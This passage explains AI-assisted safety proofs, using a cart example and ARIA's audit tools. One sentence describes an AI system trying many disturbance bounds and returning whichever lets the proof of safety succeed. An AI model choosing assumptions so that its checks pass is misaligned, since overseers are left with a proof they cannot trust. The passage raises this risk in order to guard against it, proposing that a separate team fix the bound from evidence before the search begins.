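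When proofs take little effort to produce, it also becomes easier to pick whatever bound lets a proof succeed. An AI system asked to prove the cart safe could try a thousand disturbance bounds in a minute and return one that works, such as 0.19 metres. A separate team can prevent this by setting the bound from evidence before the proof search begins.

AI can also help with the audit. ARIA's programme includes tools that search for hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples, and that compare a model with new observations during operation. For the cart, such a tool might detect that every reading in the log came from a dry floor and suggest a test on a wet one, which a person would still have to carry out.
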